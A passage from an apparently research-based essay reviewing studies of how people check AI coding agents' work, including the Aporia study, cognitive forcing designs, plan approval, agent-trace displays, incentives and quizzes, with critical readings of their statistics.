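Each person described about 11 policies with Aporia and 10 with Claude Code, so these percentages correspond to roughly half a false belief per person with Aporia and one and a quarter with Claude Code, or about 7 and 18 in total across all 14 people. Judging a few grid entries differently could change the comparison noticeably. The difference in undescribed policies could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that Aporia reduces them is weaker than the evidence that it reduces false beliefs.

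A fall in the average from 12.1% to 4.7% is a reduction of 61%. The "79% less likely" figure comes instead from a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for whether it came first or second. Fourteen people can't split evenly into the four combinations of tool order and task order, so one tool may have had slightly easier sessions, which the adjustment is meant to correct for.

The model may also weight people differently from the averages, which appear to give each participant equal weight. A model of this type normally gives more weight to people who described more policies. Suppose one person describes 20 policies and gets one wrong (5%), and another describes four and gets one wrong (25%). The average of their error rates is 15%, but together they got 2 of 24 policies wrong, or 8.3%. It is unclear how much of the gap between 61% and 79% comes from the weighting and how much from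 the adjustment.

The model's estimate for matches is also larger than the averages show. The average rose from 88% to 94%, an increase of 7%, while the model's estimate is 14%. An increase of 14% on 88% would give slightly more than 100%, so the model's starting point must be lower. Its two estimates would be consistent if Aporia cut mismatches from about 15% to about 3%. The average mismatch rates, 4.7% against 12.1%, show more plainly what happened to these 14 people. They amount to a reduction of 61%, which is also within the interval for the model's estimate.

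That interval is probably still too narrow, because the model, as Kasibatla and colleagues describe it, has no term for the individual participant. One forgotten check in the code can make several cells wrong at once, so mismatches from the same person are not independent evidence.

### Better understanding or better code

Kasibatla and colleagues conclude that participants understood their code more accurately with Aporia. But a description can also become more accurate because the code has improved. P12 presumably meant unrelated users to see nothing, and would have described the code correctly if the agent had protected the PDF. Aporia gave the agent explicit decisions and tests, which may have helped it write code that did what participants intended. They could then describe the code correctly by recalling their intentions, without knowing any more about the code itself.

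It hardly matters to the conference organiser which explanation is correct, since there are fewer false beliefs either way. It would matter if the programmer later had to change the code by hand. The comparison covers who can see what and how reviewers qualify, but not how the program enforces these rules or which files are involved. A programmer could therefore get every cell right and still not know their way around the codebase.

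The recordings contain some direct evidence of learning. P11 had never used a system for managing papers and assumed that its administrators reviewed all the papers. While thinking about a question, P11 worked out that administrators and reviewers were separate roles. P4 would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it after Aporia pointed to code that already imposed one. Accepting the limit was reasonable, although the limit in the code could have been an old mistake that P4 was now repeating.

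### Three times as many decisions

Nine participants said that Aporia raised considerations they had not thought of. P1 thought they would have missed at least five of their decisions without its questions. Participants were also asked what had made them realise there was a decision to make. After using Aporia they most often named the questions, whereas after using Claude Code they most often named their own knowledge or experience, which newcomers have less of.

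By the researchers' count, participants made 2.99 times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the researchers counted every answer to an Aporia question as a decision but had to divide people's messages to Claude Code into decisions of about the same size. Answering a question also did not necessarily involve much thought. P9 admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them.

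The extra decisions did not measurably add to people's workload. Ratings of mental demand were 2.50 with Aporia and 2.43 with Claude Code, and none of the other workload ratings differed significantly. With 14 people, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Still, four participants said that Aporia was less draining, and P4 explained that they didn't have to identify the decisions themselves. In the cost-benefit model of checking, the questions reduce c, because the user no longer has to search a plan for its assumptions.

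Seven participants complained that Aporia was slow enough to break their concentration, and several found its interface too complicated. Some could not tell which questions mattered most or when they had answered enough to start. Two preferred Claude Code's simpler flow.

### Confidence before and after reflection

Participants rated their confidence that the code matched their intentions before and after answering survey questions that made them review their work in detail. With Aporia, the two ratings correlated at 0.70, so the people who were most confident at first mostly remained the most confident. With Claude Code, the correlation was 0.26, which was not distinguishable from zero. Kasibatla and colleagues take this to mean that people using Aporia had already done their thinking during the task.

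Participants' comments during the survey support this. Seven voiced doubts about their Claude Code solutions when they had to describe them. P3 (not the student whose false belief came back through the prompt) realised that a paper's status might affect who should see what, and said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." The researchers did not observe such doubts after participants used Aporia.

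The correlations are weaker evidence. One is statistically significant and the other is not, but that doesn't establish that they differ. A rough calculation, which treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. A high correlation can also come from people who are wrong and stay sure of themselves. P4 said that having answered all those questions would make them "pretty confident". Answering the questions gave P4 good reason to be sure of what they wanted, but not of what the agent had built.

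### Tests that few people read

The tests were supposed to connect the programmer's decisions to the code, but they were the least popular part of Aporia. Participants rated them 3.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 for the questions and 4.4 for the Decision Bank. Seven of the 14 participants were neutral about whether the tests were useful, and three disagreed that they were. Eleven said they did not always look at the tests, whichever tool produced them. P7 found them too long and hard to verify.

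Five people found a use for the tests that didn't require reading their code. They went through the tests to see which features had changed, then tried those features on the website. P12 read the names of the new tests aloud and worked out from them which page to visit next. A list of tests can therefore help users decide what to check even if they never inspect the tests themselves. But it helps only with what the tests cover, and a list with no test for the PDF's address would not have led anyone to check it.

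Reading the tests might not have helped much either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line stating something that must be true when the program runs, much like the comparison in a test. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49% accuracy, but felt about equally confident in both. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit. People reading one of Aporia's tests would have had an advantage over these programmers, because they could compare it with a decision they had made. Several participants in Aporia's study did trace tests back to their decisions.

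### The questions come from the agent

Aporia moves many choices from the agent to the programmer, but the agent still determines which choices the programmer sees. A question about whether reviewers may see the authors' names doesn't prompt the programmer to think about the PDF, which may have the same names on its first page. The yes-or-no format also leaves out options a conference might want, such as hiding the names until the reviews are in or letting each organiser choose. Five participants liked the format because it let them quickly approve decisions that agreed with their own thinking, but it also makes it easy to say yes by reflex, as P9 did with some of the questions.

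A long series of sensible questions can also lead users to trust that no important question is missing. P12 said that Aporia "kept lining up with things that I thought were appropriate" and concluded, "I trust this process." This is some evidence that the questions were good, but not that they were complete, because seeing that every question is relevant doesn't tell a person anything about the topics that never came up.

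Programmers could escape the agent's framing by entering decisions of their own. Kasibatla and colleagues include these in the total number of decisions but do not report how many there were. The only one they describe is P9's rule that nobody should review a paper if they had mentored or funded its authors. P9 knew the subject well enough to propose a sensible rule for a conference, but did not know NotCRP, which held no information about mentoring or funding and so could not apply the rule. References to the code, like those that came with the agent's own questions, might have exposed the problem.

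The published ratios allow an estimate of how many decisions people volunteered with Claude Code. Participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in reply to questions with Aporia as with Claude Code. For every 100 decisions they made in total with Aporia, they made about 33 with Claude Code, and at most 7 of those 33 could have been replies to questions. They therefore volunteered at least 26. If they volunteered fewer than 26 of the 100 with Aporia, its questions replaced some of the thinking people would otherwise have done unprompted. There is no way to tell without a count of the custom decisions.

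The objection is more serious when the user wants to know why something has gone wrong. In the missing-orders example, a tool like Aporia might generate the question "Should the report include orders placed up to 3 a.m.?" and point to real code that handles dates. The manager can answer yes or no, but the time-zone theory goes unchallenged either way. The reason 40 orders are missing is a fact, so nobody can settle it by choosing, as the organiser can with who may see an author's name. Both NotCRP tasks involved designing new behaviour. Aporia's results are therefore encouraging mainly for unnoticed design choices, and they provide little evidence about wrong diagnoses like the one P11 got from ChatGPT.

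Pail, an earlier programming environment by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, tracks decisions and points out those the model made without telling the user. It also suggests other ways to frame the problem. For all 11 people who tried it, at least one alternative they had not considered influenced their design. But they struggled to keep up with the amount of information and the model's changes to the code. Aporia's short questions are easier to handle, perhaps because they take the user's goal as given.

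Another approach is to look for hidden choices after the agent has written the code. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) prompts a model to list every design decision in the code that the user's request did not require, with at least one realistic alternative to each. Its categories include error handling and security. Because the list starts from finished code, it could in principle include something that no question had raised, such as a PDF that anyone can download. But it covers only the code that the model generated, so for the shop's report it could include the wider time window, with other windows as alternatives, but not the payment filter, which is in the old code.

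## Interfaces that make people think before accepting

Aporia asks its questions before and while the agent writes code. Other designs leave the AI's output unchanged but add a step between seeing it and accepting it, such as a delay, a question or a better view of what the agent did. The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in their 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing.

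A design that only made people more suspicious would reduce over-reliance, but they would reject correct work too. It also matters whether a design helps people who don't know the system, and whether it gets them to check the work independently or just to read the agent's account more closely.

### Waiting, asking or answering first

The 199 participants in this experiment looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing each time from about ten options. A simulated AI advised them. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

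The two simple designs immediately showed people the suggestion and an explanation of how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One of them also displayed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation, but not straight away. In "on demand", people had to click a button to see them. In "update", they answered without help first and could then change their answer. In "wait", they first saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. For comparison, some people answered without AI.

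When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient to remove as follows:

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose correctly | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanation | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| No AI | – | 49% | – |

Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the performance lost to the wrong advice. The benefit was smaller for the whole decision, which included the replacement. Over-reliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best.

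Across all the questions, people removed the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as with simple explanations (56%). If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, it must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the rounded averages puts accuracy on those questions at about 67% with forcing and 72% without it, though the difference may be chance. On these numbers, forcing would reduce overall accuracy for any AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile if accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

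"Update" is the design most likely to produce an independent check, because people give their first answers without the AI's influence. But many participants had some relevant knowledge, since people with no AI got 49% of these questions right. A newcomer to a codebase may have none. If the manager in the missing-orders example had to name a cause before seeing the agent's explanation, they could only guess.

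### Who liked it and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the direct comparison gives this only limited support. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the comparison designs (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system did not differ significantly. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted their interface more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation could arise because trusting people follow more advice, whatever the interface.

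The researchers also divided participants by their "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher-scoring half, forcing reduced over-reliance on the choice of ingredient to remove from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance. Forcing significantly improved the whole decision only for the higher-scoring half. But both halves got better at finding the right ingredient by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so it is less clear that forcing helped the higher-scoring half more. That half was also the one that liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

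Later results are mixed. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) adapted "update" to a writing task by having people write their own response before they saw a language model's. This did not offset the damage from the model's invented content. People also relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write first. They had found writing first too much work and, according to the paper, may have compensated by relying on the AI afterwards. A tool that forces people to think about some changes might therefore make them more careless with the rest.

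*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Withholding information can make people think, but it also leaves them less to check. In another study the paper cites, showing part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with showing no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better.

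One proposed remedy is to use forcing selectively. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving it for the few decisions where it would help most, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* recommends it when the AI is not highly confident. Neither paper tested its proposal. Relying on the AI's confidence would also miss the errors it makes confidently.

### Asking about the assumptions in a plan

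A plan for a whole task is harder to judge than a suggestion about one ingredient. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as reorganising council meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw the source text, a plan written by GPT-4o and a draft based on the plan. Three plans contained a planted error, which also affected the draft. One plan had a wrong step, another lacked a necessary step and the third had irrelevant extra steps.

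Before giving a final verdict, one group had to choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed in proposing it. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and the fourth only clicked "Proceed". The questions had no right or wrong answers.

People who thought about assumptions had the lowest over-reliance, and those who considered "what if" had the highest. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions, so the experiment doesn't establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. The assumptions group also had the lowest rate of wrongly rejecting correct drafts, though that difference could be chance too.

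But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions questions as with none. The adjustment reversed the order of all four groups. It also showed people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, not worse as in the unadjusted figures. Yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent. The reversal may have occurred because accurate and inaccurate answers were swapped in the model, in which case the adjusted results would support the assumptions questions. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against those questions.

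Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although the group given those questions had the highest over-reliance. People's opinions of an interface are a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors.

A question about assumptions can help someone who doesn't know the system notice the agent's framing. If the manager's agent had proposed finding the code that sets the report's time window, such a question might have led the manager to notice the assumption that orders were missing because of their times. But it wouldn't show the manager how to test that assumption. Each question also starts from a step in the plan, so the questions can't cover steps that the agent left out. Ghosh and colleagues' participants had the whole source text, always under 1,000 words, in front of them, but a newcomer to a codebase would have far more to search.

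### Editing the plan and approving each action

In He and colleagues' experiment with everyday tasks, letting people edit an agent's plan did not help them judge whether to trust it, and it also did some harm. One task was to set an alarm for weekday mornings and move Thursday's to the evening, and the agent's original plan was correct. The agent completed this task correctly about 92% of the time when people could not edit the plan and 78% when they could. This drop was about as large as the gain from editing the flawed plan that missed a transaction.

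People who could edit the plans used the "delete step" button 394 times and "add step" 183 times. These totals cover both good and bad plans, so they don't show which edits were mistakes. Still, a person can delete a step just because it looks odd, while adding a missing step requires knowing that something is missing.

Half of the participants could also intervene while the agent carried out the plan. They saw each action before it happened and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. This helped most on a request for a trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent worked alone, 3% to 6% of these tasks ended correctly, compared with 22% to 23% when people approved its actions.

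Users can compare an itinerary with their own request without knowing how the booking system works, and this check is independent because the request existed before the agent interpreted it. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who could make this check ended up with the wrong trip. Across all six tasks, the final success rates for the four combinations of editing and approval ranged from 47% to 56%, with no reliable difference between them. Being able to approve actions also did not improve people's judgement of whether the result was correct.

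The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model even at the time, and a better agent would make different mistakes. The findings about users may hold for longer. Editing the plan increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Experience with automated assistants did not make up for failing to check the task, and people with more of it were slightly worse at judging whether to trust the outcome.

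Editing may work better when the work is divided into subgoals and assumptions that users can change. *AI Watchdog* cites a design that did this for data analysis and improved users' ability to verify and steer the output. Users may find an assumption about the data easier to judge than a sequence of steps, for much the same reason that Aporia's questions suited newcomers.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

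The record of an agent's actions is more detailed than its final summary, but slow to read in full. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer or a web browser. It first examined how 12 people checked such an agent with existing displays, then tested a new display, also with 12 participants. People found errors faster with the new display, by about 0.65 standard deviations.

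Faster checking lowers c in the cost-benefit model, but it does not necessarily lead people to accept fewer wrong results. They may find the same errors sooner and still miss the others. People in a study about finding errors also have a reason to open the record, while an ordinary user who is happy with the result may never open it.

*AgentGUI* (2026) measures how quickly and accurately people find information in a display, which is further removed from whether they accept the agent's conclusions. Eight people used two displays of long agent runs and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. Somebody could answer all of these questions correctly about the agent in the missing-orders example and still believe that the problem was time zones.

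Showing users the agent's sources goes further, because the content of a web page or file doesn't depend on what the agent says about it. *HANSEL* (2026) lets people open and interact with the pages behind a web agent's answer, with short titles and the relevant information highlighted. Participants used both this interface and one with ordinary links to the sources, and rated how much each helped them notice incorrect information or missing steps. As the "what if" questions showed, a design can get high ratings of this kind without reducing over-reliance.

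Evidence pages should be good at showing even someone new to the subject that an answer contradicts its own source. They are less useful when the agent looked in the wrong place. In the shop example, the page would highlight real date-handling code that matches the agent's description. It would omit the payment filter because the agent never looked at it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* identifies this as an open challenge. Users may need to see what the agent searched for and failed to find, which sources it never examined, and which of its decisions had the largest effects. In the shop's report, a list of order-handling files the agent never opened could have led a programmer to the filter. This remains a proposal, and the list could be very long in a large codebase.

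### Labels that express uncertainty

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the design that displayed the AI's confidence did no better than the one with only an explanation, although a confidence label is easy to add and quick to read. In another experiment on confidence scores, cited by He and colleagues, the researchers concluded that matching people's trust to the AI's reliability was not sufficient to improve their decisions.

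A label can help only if the AI tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. It would have been of little use against a confident time-zone diagnosis. Like a general warning, even an accurate label doesn't show newcomers where to look. A more useful message would identify the uncertain claim and give a way to test it, for example "I have not confirmed that the server's clock is ahead; compare it with the shop's." The user could then check this independently without reading any code. None of these experiments tested a message like this.

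### Bonuses and feedback

People might check more if they had a better reason to. Shaw and Nave tested this in the third of their experiments on cognitive surrender. All three experiments used short reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

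Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each problem, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong.

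People who got a wrong answer from the chatbot followed it 79.8% of the time. Some would have given the same answer alone, because the chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes that people naturally make. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm, though it includes people who never opened the chat. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

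Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people followed wrong answers. In the second experiment, they did so about as often with a 30-second limit (72%) as without one (75%).

The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. The others got no bonus and no feedback.

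| Result | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's correct answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the problem when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the problem when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved a problem with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

(The first two rows include only problems on which people consulted the chatbot.)

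Of the interventions described here, the bonus and feedback together have the clearest evidence of reducing acceptance of wrong answers without making people reject more correct ones. But people still followed more than half of the wrong answers they received, and they did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than on a problem they had to solve alone.

Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so we can't tell which one helped. A bonus gives people more to lose from an error. Feedback shows them that the chatbot is often wrong, and may also help them recognise the kind of problem they tend to get wrong. An employer could copy the bonus, but someone working on an unfamiliar system rarely gets prompt and reliable feedback. The missing-orders fix, for example, appeared to work, and the manager might not have discovered for months that it hadn't.

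The problems also differ from an unfamiliar system because each contains everything needed to solve it. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add 10 cents to the bat's $1.10 and see that the total is too high. People can therefore check their answers independently by thinking carefully. But thinking carefully about the agent's explanation would not have revealed a payment filter in a file the manager had never seen.

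### Quizzes before a change goes through

A quiz could provide some of the missing feedback. A coding tool might apply a change only after the user has adequately explained it or predicted what it will do. The nearest evidence is a study, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, of beginning programmers who had to explain their reasoning step by step before they received the AI's code. This kept them engaged and stopped them from copying passively, but learning to program is a different goal from catching an agent's mistakes.

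None of the experiments described here made people pass a quiz before they could accept an agent's change. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study took a quiz only after submitting their websites, so their scores can't show whether expecting a quiz would have made them reject faulty code.

The choice of questions would matter. If they were based on the agent's summary, the accepted answer to "Why were the orders missing?" might be "time zones". The manager would pass the quiz easily and probably feel more certain afterwards. Asking for an explanation in the manager's own words would have the same weakness if the agent marked it.

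A question about a particular case could do better, provided that the tool runs the program to get the answer. Suppose the tool picks an order at random from the warehouse's list and asks whether the repaired report will include it. The manager says yes every time, since the report is supposed to be complete. Of the 1,000 orders on the list, 40 are still missing from the report, so one random order has only a 4% chance of exposing the mistake. Twenty random orders have about a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰). The manager would not need to know that the filter exists or be able to read code. (A computer could of course compare the two complete lists in an instant, which is better still once somebody has thought of it.)

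This works because the warehouse's list doesn't come from the agent. If the agent invented the test orders, it would probably choose late-night ones, and the manager would answer every question correctly. Many systems have no such outside list, so a quiz there could ask only about cases that the user or a colleague supplies.

A quiz would also add time to every correct change. After the first few quizzes, people might guess or paste the questions into another chatbot. They might also become less careful with changes that have no quiz, as happened when the forced writing step disappeared.

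### What coding tools already include

Tools mostly present information and ask for approval, as Cursor and Aider do with diffs and Claude Code does with plans.

Developers want some of these features. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 files of standing instructions that software engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. In some files, engineers told the agent to compare options and present a plan for approval before acting. In others, they told it to ask for help when unsure, or to run tests before calling the work complete. The files show what engineers expect from an agent, but not whether they read the plans they ask for or catch errors in them.

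The direct evidence on plan approval, from He and colleagues' experiment and the Aporia study, is discouraging. The case for diffs is stronger, because they show the actual changes and would have revealed the deleted camera commands in one scientist's script. But that is a single incident, and none of these studies compared how many wrong changes people accepted from the same agent with and without a diff.

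Aider also automatically accepted any pending edits when the user sent a new prompt, which worked against careful review. Requiring a separate click to accept them would be a very mild form of cognitive forcing, much like "on demand", and would be easy to test.
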